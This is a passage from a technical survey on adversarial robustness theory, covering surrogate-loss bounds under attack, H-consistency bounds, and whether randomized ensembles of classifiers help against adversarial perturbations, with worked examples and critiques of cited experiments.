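The square root is unavoidable for smooth losses. Frank reports that Frongillo and Waggoner proved in 2021 that convex losses cannot improve on it if they are Lipschitz and locally strictly convex. Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves upper and lower bounds with square-root growth for smooth margin losses and extends them to several labels.

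The slow rate comes from inputs where η is close to 1/2. Under Massart's noise condition, |η − 1/2| ≥ α almost everywhere. The ratio θ/Ψ(θ) is then largest at θ = 2α, so the excess error is at most 2α/Ψ(2α) times the excess risk. For the logistic loss with α = 1/4, this factor is 3.8.

### The ρ-margin loss

The ρ-margin loss has the simplest bound in the adversarial setting. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess adversarial ρ-margin risk for every distribution and every budget.

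The proof has two steps. First, as we showed in the section on duality, the smallest adversarial ρ-margin risk equals the smallest adversarial error because the two losses have the same C*_φ. We call this common value V.

Next, the ρ-margin loss is 1 at every margin of zero or less and is never negative. Whenever the adversary can cause an error, the loss under attack is therefore 1, so R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f) for every f. Subtracting V from both sides gives

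R^ε(f) − V ≤ R^ε_φ(f) − V.

The constant cannot be less than 1, because a score function that takes only the values ρ and −ρ has a ρ-margin risk equal to its error.

The first step also works for the shifted sigmoid, but the second fails. With τ = 1, the loss at a margin of zero is only 0.731, so the adversarial error can exceed the surrogate risk. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed left bounds for other losses as an open problem.

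### A linear bound when the attack stays away from ties

Frank solved much of that problem in 2025. Suppose that some attack that is optimal for φ leaves |η* − 1/2| ≥ α at almost every point with mass, and let

Δ = φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − α).

If Δ > 0, then

excess adversarial error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) × (excess surrogate risk)/Δ,

where the constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. The condition is Massart's, applied to the attacked data instead of the original data. For losses with C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), the learner can always take α = 0, and the bound holds on every distribution.

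**The proof, example by example.** Fix an attack that meets the condition, and suppose it moves a positive example from x to x′. This example contributes two non-negative amounts to the excess surrogate risk:

- a is the highest value of φ(f) in the ball around x minus its value at x′.
- b is the conditional risk of the score f(x′) minus the smallest conditional risk at x′.

Averaged over all examples of both classes, these amounts add up to the three parts S1, S0 and E from the proof of consistency. The zero-one loss gives two similar amounts, A and B. A is 1 if the adversary could cause an error somewhere in the ball but f is right at x′, and 0 otherwise. B is |2η*(x′) − 1| if f predicts the less likely label at x′, and 0 otherwise. By weak duality, the excess adversarial error is at most the average of A + B, so it is enough to show that A + B ≤ 2.618(a + b)/Δ for each example.

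For a convex loss, predicting the less likely label makes b at least Δ, so B ≤ b/Δ. Frank shows that this inequality also holds for the other losses, which completes the case A = 0.

If A = 1, the score is positive at x′ but zero or less at some point in the ball, so the loss at that point is at least φ(0). Let β > 0 satisfy φ(β) = φ(0) − 0.382Δ. There are two cases.

- If f(x′) ≥ β, the loss at x′ is at most φ(β), so a ≥ 0.382Δ. This gives A ≤ 2.618a/Δ.
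- If 0 < f(x′) < β, the loss at x′ is at least φ(β) under either label. The conditional risk there is then at least 0.618Δ above its minimum, which gives A ≤ 1.618b/Δ. Adding B ≤ b/Δ brings the total to 2.618b/Δ.

Frank chose 0.382 so that the two cases have the same constant. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative examples. In the ball example, where the logistic loss fails, a stays small because all the scores are close to zero. The second case shows that near-zero scores make b large unless the attacked labels are nearly tied.

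**The size of the constants.** The table gives the factor that multiplies the excess surrogate risk.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | Smallest adversarial error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no bound | 13.1 | 5.24 | 1 |
| Logistic | no bound | 130 | 20.0 | 1.44 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 11.3 | 7.91 | 5.44 | 1.37 |
| ρ-margin | 5.24 | 4.36 | 3.49 | 1 |

The last column gives the earlier bound for separated classes, which has the factor 1/φ(0) and which Frank states as a separate theorem. A learner can use this bound without solving the dual problem, because the excess surrogate risk equals the surrogate risk when the classes are separated.

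The direct proof gives a factor of 1 in every column of the ρ-margin row, so the general theorem is not sharp. Frank leaves the best constants open.

**An example with α = 1/4.** Inputs are uniform on the two intervals [−1 − g, −g] and [g, 1 + g]. The label +1 has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right one. If ε ≤ g, the adversary can make the intervals overlap in at most one point, and Frank shows that leaving the data alone is an optimal attack. The theorem applies with α = 1/4, and the factor is 20.0 for the logistic loss and 5.24 for the hinge loss.

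We can also find the smallest possible factors in this example. If the ball around an input contains scores of both signs, the adversary can cause an error under either label. The conditional error is then 1 instead of 1/4, and the conditional surrogate risk is at least φ(0). The ratio of excess error to excess risk is therefore at most 0.75/0.131 ≈ 5.7 for the logistic loss and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for the hinge loss. Inputs whose balls contain only wrong predictions have smaller ratios. Scores of 1/n at rational points and −1/n at irrational points approach both bounds as n grows, so the factor in the general theorem is about 3.5 times larger than necessary.

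For budgets slightly above g, the attack creates ties, as in the earlier example where the two intervals touch, so no bound can hold for the hinge or logistic loss. Frank leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee that the attacked data satisfy Massart's condition for some α below 1/2.

### When the attacked data come close to ties

The normal distributions violate Massart's condition at every budget, because η* passes continuously through 1/2. For losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), Frank proved a further bound that holds whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. It combines two functions:

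- Ψ measures how much surrogate risk a wrong prediction costs without an adversary, as above.
- h(r) is the attacked mass at points where η* is within r of 1/2, for an optimal attack that leaves no exact ties. H is the smallest concave function that is never below h.

If the excess surrogate risk is z, let θ be the number for which Ψ(θ) = z/6. The excess adversarial error is then at most

6θ + 6√(2e·H(θ)·ln(1/(2H(θ)))),

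as long as H(θ) is at most 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18. For larger values the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

The 6θ term is the classical bound with a larger constant. The other term covers errors that the fixed attack misses. Near a tie, such errors can add little to the surrogate risk, so their number depends on how much attacked mass lies there. Frank weights each example by its distance from a tie and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the surrogate risk, which produces the square root. The factor 6 comes from two classes with three cases each, and she regards it as an artifact of the proof.

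**The normal distributions.** Frank applies this bound to two equally likely normal classes with means μ0 < μ1 and standard deviation σ. Her statement of the example has slips. The attack that shifts each class by ε towards the other is optimal when μ1 − μ0 > 2ε, as her derivation assumes, but the example is introduced with the inequality reversed. She also gives the bound H(r) ≤ 16σ²r/(μ1 − μ0 − 2ε), whose right side has units of length although H is a probability. Repeating the calculation with the density included gives

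H(r) ≤ 8σr/(√(2π)(μ1 − μ0 − 2ε)).

This holds if h is concave, which requires the attacked means to be at most 2σ/√3 apart, not √2σ as the paper states. The bound on H grows without limit as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, and at that budget the convex losses are no longer consistent.

With means of −1 and 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacked means are 1 apart, and the exact density at the midpoint gives H(r) ≤ 2.82r. No classifier can have an excess adversarial error above 0.69 in this example. Frank's bound falls below 0.69 only when the excess surrogate risk is under about 0.0007 for the hinge loss and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the logistic loss, which is far beyond the precision of ordinary training.

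The example-by-example proof of the linear bound also yields a more elementary estimate. Choose any r between 0 and 1/2, and apply that proof only to attacked mass where η* is at least r away from 1/2. On the remaining mass, h(r), the excess error per unit of mass is at most 1/2 + r. It follows that

excess adversarial error ≤ (1/2 + r)h(r) + 2.618z/(φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − r)).

In the normal example with an excess logistic risk of z = 0.0034, setting r = 0.16 gives an excess error of at most 0.46.

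The following family of classifiers shows how much excess adversarial error can remain when the excess surrogate risk is small. Outside the interval [−w, w], let f be the best score against the optimal attack. Inside the interval, let f take tiny positive values at rational points and tiny negative values at irrational points. Every example that the optimal attack moves into [−w, w] is then misclassified. At w = 0.5, the excess adversarial error is 0.19 and the excess logistic risk is 0.0034. At w = 0.1, they are 0.036 and 0.00003.

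The next table compares the rates in the normal example when the excess surrogate risk z is small. The estimate in the third column uses the best r for each z.

| Loss | Excess error of these classifiers | Elementary estimate | Growth of Frank's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.84 z^(1/2) | 2.7 z^(1/2) | (z ln(1/z))^(1/2) |
| Logistic | 1.14 z^(1/3) | 2.6 z^(1/3) | z^(1/4) (ln(1/z))^(1/2) |

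The true rates on these data are therefore z^(1/2) for the hinge loss and z^(1/3) for the logistic loss. Frank's bound gives the right rate for the hinge loss up to a logarithmic factor, but its rate for the logistic loss is too slow. Halving the excess error of these classifiers requires reducing the excess hinge risk by a factor of four or the excess logistic risk by a factor of eight.

Without an attack, the corresponding rates for these distributions are z and z^(2/3), so the attack halves both exponents. The difference comes from mistakes made where the two labels are almost equally likely. Predicting the slightly less likely label there adds almost nothing to the error without an adversary, but with one, a classifier whose scores change sign in every ball is wrong under both labels, which adds about 1/2.

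These failures also depend on thresholding the scores at zero. Frank notes that Li and Telgarsky proved a surrogate risk bound for convex losses in which the learner may instead choose the best threshold. In the ball example, where the scores are 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere, any threshold above 1/n produces a constant prediction, and the adversarial error falls from 1 to its minimum of 1/2. To choose the threshold, the learner has to estimate the adversarial error at each candidate, which requires a reliable attack.

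These bounds all concern the risk on the whole distribution, but a learner has only a sample. Frank leaves open how her bounds combine with the number of examples needed to make the adversarial surrogate risk small.

### Bounds for restricted classes

A network with a fixed architecture may be unable to approach the smallest surrogate risk over all measurable functions. Its excess risk then stays above some positive number, and so does the guarantee. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong therefore compare each classifier with the best one in the class H that the learner actually uses. Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, collects these results. An H-consistency bound has the form

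R^ε(f) − min over H of R^ε ≤ G(R^ε_φ(f) − min over H of R^ε_φ) for every f in H.

Such a bound implies consistency within H if G is continuous and G(0) = 0. It also applies to classifiers whose surrogate risk is above the minimum.

In practice the bounds usually contain an additional quantity, the minimizability gap. This is the smallest risk over H minus the average, over all inputs, of the smallest conditional risk that H allows at that input. It measures the cost of using one function for all inputs. Write M_φ for the gap of the surrogate and M for the gap of the error. If the conditional excess error is never more than Γ(conditional excess surrogate risk) for some concave function Γ, then Jensen's inequality gives

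excess error within H ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk within H + M_φ) − M.

The dependence on H can be written explicitly. For example, when there is no adversary and H is the class of linear functions w·x + b on the unit ball with |b| ≤ B, the hinge loss has Γ(z) = z/min(B, 1). The factor grows as B shrinks below 1, because near the origin all scores are then close to zero, where right and wrong predictions have nearly the same hinge loss. The thesis proves that no smaller factor works in a bound of this form that holds for all distributions.

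Under attack, the gap can be large even if H contains every measurable function. In the introduction's two-point example, the gap is 0.5 for the error and 0.693 for the logistic loss, and training cannot reduce either gap.

The thesis proves that, under mild conditions on H, the adversarial versions of convex losses and of the ordinary sigmoid have no useful bound. The functions x₁/n from the earlier counterexample show why, if H contains them and the zero function. With a single input at the origin and η = 1/2, the excess surrogate risk of x₁/n tends to zero as n grows, while its excess adversarial error stays at 1/2. Both gaps are zero because there is only one input, so any valid G must be at least 1/2 at arbitrarily small arguments and cannot guarantee a small error.

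For the adversarial ρ-margin loss, the thesis gives bounds for linear functions and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, with stronger versions under additional assumptions on the distribution. But if H contains the constant functions ρ and −ρ, the smallest conditional risk at each input is min(η, 1 − η) for both the surrogate and the error. With Γ(z) = z, the inequality above then reduces to R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f), which holds for any class. This inequality bounds the excess error within H by the excess surrogate risk plus the fixed difference between the lowest ρ-margin risk in H and the lowest adversarial error in H. If that difference is 0.2, a function that minimizes the surrogate risk over H may still have an adversarial error 0.2 above the lowest in H.

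When H is the set of all measurable functions, strong duality makes the difference zero, so the inequality becomes the bound of Frank and Niles-Weed. For a particular network architecture, nobody knows the difference in advance. Frank leaves open whether her bounds could improve those for restricted classes.

**Smooth adversarial losses.** Mao, Mohri and Zhong also used H-consistency bounds to design losses for training with several labels. They start from comp-sum losses, which apply a concave function to a sum of terms that depend on differences between scores. Cross-entropy is an example. If F_j is the score for label j and y is the correct label, it equals

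ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(F_j − F_y)).

The comp-sum family also includes the mean absolute error 1 − p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct label. A smooth term is added to make such a loss suitable for training under attack. The resulting smooth adversarial comp-sum losses have H-consistency bounds, and the training method minimizes them with regularization.

Their experiments compared this method with TRADES on three sets of small colour images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They ran each method three times and tested the networks with AutoAttack and with a projected gradient attack on the margin. According to the thesis, the new method was more accurate than TRADES in every setting, on both attacked and unaltered images.

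This comparison is now dated. The work on these losses is from 2023, and the version of TRADES used as the state of the art came from a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the theory, because the two methods minimize different objectives, and a loss can train better for reasons unrelated to an H-consistency bound, such as more useful gradients. A fairer test would compare losses that are similarly easy to optimize but differ in whether they have a bound.

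### A lower surrogate risk with a higher error

A surrogate risk bound limits the error of one classifier at a time, so it does not rule out the reversed rankings described earlier. Le and colleagues proved that, for cross-entropy and several other margin-based losses, at every positive budget there is a finite data set on which a classifier with adversarial error arbitrarily close to 1 has a lower adversarial surrogate risk than one with zero adversarial error.

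A similar pair of classifiers to the earlier one for the shifted sigmoid exists for the logistic loss. Under attack, one classifier gives every example a margin of 0.01, so it makes no errors, and its risk is 0.688. The other gives 2% of the examples a very large margin and the remaining 98% a margin of −0.01. Its error is 98%, but its risk is only 0.98 × 0.698 ≈ 0.684. The logistic loss is almost the same for small positive and small negative margins, so a few very large margins can lower the risk by more than many narrow errors raise it.

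Both classifiers satisfy the linear bound for separated classes, which limits the adversarial error to the risk divided by ln 2. This gives a limit of 99.3% for the perfect classifier and 98.7% for the bad one. The limit is close to the bad classifier's actual error but far above the perfect classifier's error of zero. The bound becomes useful for both only at much lower risks. For example, an adversarial logistic risk of 0.0069 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 1%.

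Le and colleagues found reversed pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks, so this can happen outside constructed examples, but the pairs don't show how often it happens. Their attack searches for harmful inputs near each image, then sets how much probability to move to each one. It finds only lower bounds on the worst-case risks, so a stronger attack could change the order of a close pair. A learner choosing between two trained networks should therefore compare their errors under a strong attack rather than their adversarial cross-entropy.

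## What randomized classifiers add under a surrogate loss

The theorems so far assume that the learner commits to one score function. A learner could instead keep several, announce the probability of using each, and draw one only after the adversary has perturbed the input. Randomizing this way helps the player who commits first in many games, but in robust classification it helps only for some combinations of loss, available functions and number of labels.

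### Mixing and averaging

Let μ be a probability distribution over score functions. The adversary knows μ but not which function the learner will draw, so the adversarial surrogate risk of the mixture is

R^ε_φ(μ) = ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} E_{f∼μ}[φ(f(x+h))] dP1(x) + ∫ sup_{‖h‖≤ε} E_{f∼μ}[φ(−f(x+h))] dP0(x).

If the adversary could see which function was drawn, the supremum would move inside the expectation, and the risk would be the average of the individual functions' risks, which is never below the lowest of them. Without an attack (ε = 0), the risk is the same average, so randomization gains nothing. Any gain comes from making the adversary choose a single perturbation against several functions at once.

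The learner can also average the same functions into a single deterministic score function F(x) = E_{f∼μ}[f(x)], whose loss is φ(yF(x)) instead of the average of φ(yf(x)). The two objectives can rank the options differently. In the earlier example of a game without a value, the adversary can move a positive example from 0 to any point in [−1, 1], and each of the two available functions is +1 except at one end, where it is −1.

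| Learner's choice | Logistic risk | ρ-margin risk, ρ = 1 | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two functions | 1.313 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin flip between them | 0.813 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their averaged score | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |

The coin flip halves the error because the adversary cannot make both functions wrong with the same move. The averaged score is 0 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and a score of 0 counts as a prediction of −1, so the adversary always succeeds. (Replacing −1 by −1.1 in both functions has the same effect without a tie.) Yet the averaged score has the lowest logistic risk.

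*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that the adversarial error of a mixture never exceeds that of its worst member. The paper also constructs two linear classifiers whose averaged score has a higher adversarial error than either classifier alone. This can happen when the functions' wrong scores are large in magnitude. If one function scores two positive examples 1 and −3 and the other scores them −3 and 1, each classifies one example correctly, but their average is −1 on both and misclassifies them.

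### All measurable functions and two labels

When there are two labels and the learner can use any measurable score function, no mixture has a lower adversarial surrogate risk than the best single function, whatever the shape of φ. This follows from Frank and Niles-Weed's duality theorem.

Fix an optimal attack (P0*, P1*). The risk of a mixture μ is at least its expected loss against this one attack, which is the average over f of the payoff K(f, P0*, P1*). Each of these payoffs is at least ∫ C*_φ(η*) dP*, because C*_φ is the lowest conditional risk that any score can achieve. Therefore

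R^ε_φ(μ) ≥ E_{f∼μ}[K(f, P0*, P1*)] ≥ ∫ C*_φ(η*(x)) dP*(x) = min over f of R^ε_φ(f),

where the last step is strong duality. The argument only needs f(x) to be measurable in f and x together, so that we can exchange the expectation with the integrals.

The proof of the duality theorem already implies this result. For any mixture, the average losses E[φ(−f)] and E[φ(f)] form one of the pairs (h0, h1) in the enlarged problem. Enlarging the problem doesn't lower the minimum, so mixtures cannot lower it either.

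For the zero-one loss, we can find the single classifier directly. Let q(x) be the probability that a classifier drawn from the mixture predicts +1 at x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that predicts +1 where q(x) > t. Suppose q ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 in the ball around a positive example. The adversary moves the example to where q is 0.3, and the mixture errs with probability 0.7. The deterministic classifier errs under attack exactly when t is at least 0.3, which holds for 70% of thresholds. The same calculation works for negative examples, so the mixture's adversarial error is the average of the deterministic classifiers' adversarial errors over all thresholds, and at least one of these classifiers does as well as the mixture.

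That threshold need not be 1/2. In the ball example with random labels, suppose q is 0.51 at the centre and 0.49 elsewhere. The mixture then has an adversarial error of 0.51, but thresholding q at 1/2 raises the error to 1.

### Convex losses and convex classes

The argument above fails if the learner can use only some functions, because strong duality may fail. For convex losses, Jensen's inequality gives a different argument. At every point x′ that the adversary can reach,

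φ(yF(x′)) ≤ E_{f∼μ}[φ(yf(x′))].

The inequality still holds after we take the supremum over the ball and average over the examples, so R^ε_φ(F) ≤ R^ε_φ(μ). **If φ is convex and the class contains the averages of its members, the averaged score is at least as good as the mixture.** Linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 form such a class, but those with ‖w‖ = 1 do not.

The argument works for any number of labels. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, so averaging the probability vectors gives a cross-entropy under attack no higher than the expected cross-entropy from drawing one at random. The average is also a probability vector, so mixtures gain nothing over the set of all soft classifiers.

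Randomizing can still help when neither argument applies, as in the table above. Suppose the learner may use the two functions and all their weighted averages, which form a convex class. Every weighted average has a score of zero or less at x = 1 or x = −1, so its ρ-margin risk is still 1, while a coin flip between the two functions achieves 0.5. Neither argument rules out this gain, because the ρ-margin loss is not convex and the class is restricted.

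With a convex loss, a mixture can have lower risk than every single function in the class only if the class is non-convex. Networks with a fixed architecture form such a class, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally produces a function that no single network of that size can represent. The averaged output has a logistic risk no higher than the mixture's, but computing it requires running every network on each input, while the mixture runs only one.

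With three or more labels and the zero-one loss, a mixture can even beat the best measurable deterministic classifier, as the triangle example at the end of this section shows.

### A value for every class of functions

When the learner is restricted to a class of classifiers, the game may have no value, but it has one if the learner can randomize over that class. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) proves strong duality for mixtures over an arbitrary set of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture, and for any number of labels.

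The result requires the loss to be non-negative, bounded by some constant M for all classifiers and inputs, and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it can jump only where it takes the higher value at the jump. Closed balls in the input space must also be compact, as in Euclidean space. Under these conditions, the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture of classifiers equals the highest risk that an attack can force when the adversary commits first.

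The proof uses Fan's minimax theorem, which requires compactness on only one side. The payoff is linear in both the mixture and the attack, and the attacks within the budget form a convex set that is compact in the weak topology, whatever the learner's class. Allowing mixtures makes the learner's problem convex, as the pairs (h0, h1) did in the two-label proof, but here the learner may need the extra options.

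An optimal attack always exists under these assumptions, but an optimal mixture may not. Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal mixture exists if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The game then has a mixed equilibrium, a saddle point in which the learner plays a mixture. Otherwise, for every δ > 0, some mixture comes within δ of the game's value.

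Their motivating example has a negative example at 0 with probability 1/2 and positive examples at −1 and 1 with probability 1/4 each. The adversary can move each example by at most 1, and the learner has only the functions f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2. If the learner uses either function alone, the adversary can make it wrong on every example, for an error of 1. If the learner chooses between them by a fair coin flip, the adversary can still make both wrong on the positive examples by moving them to 0. But it can make at most one function wrong on the negative example, so the error drops to 3/4. An adversary who commits first can also force an error of 3/4 by moving the positive examples to 0 and splitting the negative mass equally between −1 and 1.

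Adding the averaged score and the best measurable function to the comparison shows how much this gain depends on the restriction.

| Learner's choice | Adversarial error | Adversarial logistic risk |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ or f₂ alone | 1 | 1.375 |
| A coin flip between them | 0.75 | 0.989 |
| Their averaged score, −1/2 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.724 |
| Best measurable function | 0.5 | 0.693 |

A constant prediction already beats the mixture. Meunier and colleagues describe randomization as necessary for the learner, but note that exactly when it is needed was still unknown. The duality theorem later showed that the learner never needs it when there are two labels and the learner can use any measurable function. Meunier and colleagues also proved strong duality without randomization when the parameter set is convex and the loss is convex in the parameters. They considered this result of limited use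 because convex losses were known to be poor surrogates under attack.

The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded. The ρ-margin loss and the two sigmoid losses are bounded by 1, and they satisfy the theorem's assumptions when the score functions are continuous. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it for networks with unrestricted weights. The theorem still applies if the weights and inputs lie in bounded sets and the network is continuous in both, since the scores are then bounded. Clipping cross-entropy at a maximum value also makes it bounded, but the clipped loss is not convex, so the argument from Jensen's inequality no longer applies.

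### Learning the weights of a mixture

Suppose the learner has L classifiers and only chooses their probabilities λ₁, …, λ_L. The adversarial risk on a sample is a supremum of functions that are linear in λ, so it is convex in λ even if the networks and the loss are not convex.

Meunier and colleagues give a simple algorithm for this case. At each step, an attack finds the worst move of each example against the current mixture. The algorithm measures each classifier's loss on the moved examples, lowers that classifier's probability in proportion to its loss, and projects the result back onto the set of probability vectors. With L classifiers, a loss bounded by M, and an attack accurate to within δ, the best mixture found in T steps has a risk within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the minimum. For two classifiers and a loss bounded by 1, the second term falls to 0.01 after 80,000 steps.

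Finding the perturbation that fools the most members of a mixture is NP-hard in general, even when the members are linear classifiers, because it amounts to finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors on a set of labelled points.

A regularized version replaces the exact maximum over the ball with a soft maximum. It samples m points u₁, …, u_m from the ball around an example and uses

α ln[ (1/m) Σ_j exp(ℓ(u_j)/α) ],

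where ℓ(u_j) is the expected loss of the mixture at u_j and α > 0 controls the smoothing. If three sampled points have losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the soft maximum is 0.891 at α = 0.1 and 0.999 at α = 0.001. The objective is now smooth as well as convex in λ, so accelerated gradient descent converges at a rate of 1/T² instead of 1/√T.

The smoothing introduces two errors, and lowering α tends to reduce the first but increase the second. The first, from replacing the maximum by the soft maximum, is small when α is small and a reasonable share of the ball is nearly worst-case. The second is the sampling error, which for L fixed classifiers has a bound of order M e^(M/α) √(ln L / m). With M = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.001, the value Meunier and colleagues used on images, it is e^1000, so the bound is too large to be informative. For images they also replaced random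 sampling with short gradient attacks, because random points in a high-dimensional ball rarely include a harmful one.

### Training mixtures of networks

Their synthetic experiment used 1,000 points in the plane. The negative class was normally distributed around the origin, and the positive class was an equal mixture of normal distributions around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), all with unit variance. The best mixture of ten random linear classifiers had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single one at Euclidean budgets above 2. This gain is consistent with the results above because the learner could choose only among ten functions.

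The CIFAR-10 experiments used mixtures of up to four ResNet18 networks, plus an additional run with five, and a maximum-norm attack budget of 8/255. In most training steps, the procedure picks one network at random, attacks a batch of images against the whole mixture, and updates that network on the attacked images. After a fixed number of these steps, it updates the probabilities assigned to the networks. The training attack took ten PGD steps on the mixture's expected cross-entropy. With one network, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

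The surrogate was therefore cross-entropy, with no stated bound on the loss. The duality theorem covers the choice of probabilities for fixed networks on bounded images, where the loss is bounded. It does not show that the alternating procedure finds good networks, and Meunier and colleagues call it heuristic.

They tested the networks with an adapted version of APGD, using 100 steps and five restarts. In every case, the mixtures were more than one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and they lost no accuracy on unaltered images. The five-network mixture reached 47.6% at epoch 101 but 45.3% at epoch 198, although the later version had been more accurate under a weaker 20-step attack.

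This is weak evidence for randomization. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues ran each setting twice and kept the better run. They wrote that precise conclusions were difficult because the experiments needed so much computation. The reported baseline is a single network, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging the outputs of the same networks would have done better.

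*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) built mixtures of two networks by training the second on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10, these mixtures were about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this gain came from testing with a weak attack.

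The usual attack on a mixture of classifiers follows the gradient of the expected cross-entropy. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this is the same as attacking an auxiliary classifier whose weights combine those of the members. A perturbation that fails against the auxiliary classifier might still fool one of the members and be easy to find by attacking that member directly.

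For example, suppose a positive example sits at the origin of the plane, an attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 1, and a fair coin flip decides whether it is scored by x₁ + 0.9 or x₂ + 0.9. Moving it one unit in the negative x₁ direction lowers the first score to −0.1, so the mixture errs half of the time, with an expected logistic loss of 0.543. But the expected loss is highest, at 0.601, after a diagonal move that lowers both scores to 0.193, where both classifiers are correct. An attack that perfectly maximizes the expected logistic loss would therefore miss the error, and the example would be counted as robust.

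With two labels, maximizing the logistic loss therefore reliably finds errors against a single score function but not against a mixture. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the attack that maximizes the expected logistic loss against the coin flip causes an error of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the mixture's members one at a time, adjusting the perturbation to fool each one and keeping the change unless the mixture's average accuracy rises. Under this attack, two-network mixtures trained by the 2020 method were less accurate than a single adversarially trained network for all five architectures tested on CIFAR-10. Meunier and colleagues used different mixtures, but the attacks in their tests also followed the gradient of an expected loss, so their reported gains may be too high for the same reason.

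The theory also assumes that the adversary gets only one attempt. If a mixture misclassifies an altered input with probability 1/2 and the learner draws a new classifier for each attempt, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 97%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) measured this effect for randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the adversary was allowed more attempts, while that of a deterministic version stayed constant.

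### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

Suppose three equally likely classes each have one example, located at a different corner of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and the adversary can move each example by a Euclidean distance of at most ε = 1. The adversary can move any two examples to the midpoint of the side between them, but it cannot move all three to the same point.

By the result of García Trillos and García Trillos, the probabilities that a classifier guarantees to any two of the correct labels then sum to at most 1. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, only when all three guarantees are 1/2, so every classifier that minimizes it must give probability 1/2 to each of the two nearby labels at every midpoint. The adversary ensures that the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 by sending half of each class to each of its two midpoints.

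If the classifier draws a label from these outputs after the attack, the attack can make it misclassify each example with probability 1/2 but no higher, so the adversarial error is 1/2. No randomized classifier does better, since the three guarantees add up to at most 3/2.

A deterministic classifier has to choose one label at each midpoint, so it cannot classify two examples that share a midpoint correctly under attack. Every pair shares one, so the classifier can be correct on at most one of the three classes. The lowest deterministic error is therefore 2/3, which a constant prediction achieves. The result of choosing the most probable label depends on how the classifier breaks the ties. The table assumes that the correct label has the highest probability everywhere else within the attack's reach.

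| How the classifier chooses at the midpoints | Adversarial error |
|---|---|
| Draws the label from the outputs after the attack | 1/2 |
| Breaks ties in a fixed order of labels | 2/3 |
| Breaks each tie by a coin flip that the adversary sees | 3/4 on average |
| Breaks ties in a cycle: 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 1 |

In the cycle, every class loses the tie at one of its two midpoints, and the adversary moves its inputs there. Two of the eight ways to break the three ties are cycles, and the other six each protect one class, so the average is 3/4. The first and third rows use the same coin flips and differ by 1/4 only because the adversary sees the flips before moving the input in one row and not in the other.

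The failure also occurs without exact ties. If the preferred label in the cycle has probability 0.51 at each midpoint and the other label 0.49, the most probable label is well defined everywhere, but the adversarial error is still 1. The cross-entropy under attack is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.713, close to the minimum of 0.693. As the probabilities approach 1/2, the cross-entropy approaches its minimum while the error stays at 1, so cross-entropy is not consistent on this distribution.

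In the two-label ball example, a different threshold would have achieved the lowest error of any classifier, randomized or not. With three labels, the outputs of a cross-entropy minimizer guarantee 1/2 by partially protecting every class, but no rule for choosing a single label at the midpoints can achieve this. Two labels avoid this problem because only examples with opposite labels conflict, so three examples can never all conflict with one another.

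Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, analysed the triangle for general class masses. The best accuracy under attack is the largest class mass for a deterministic classifier, and the larger of that mass and 1/2 for a randomized one. The paper prints the randomized value as the optimal loss, but its linear program gives it as one minus the loss. With masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, randomizing lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.5. Randomizing doesn't help when one class has mass 1/2 or more.

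Dai and colleagues point out that deterministic classifiers are a special case of soft ones, so the optimal soft loss is a lower bound on their loss. In the triangle, this bound is 1/2, but no deterministic network can get below 2/3. With several labels, computed zero-one bounds can therefore underestimate the lowest error a deterministic classifier can achieve.

Drawing labels at random from cross-entropy outputs does not always help. In the earlier ball example where label +1 has probability 0.6, the best output is also 0.6. Drawing the label from that output gives an error of 0.48, while always predicting +1 gives 0.4.

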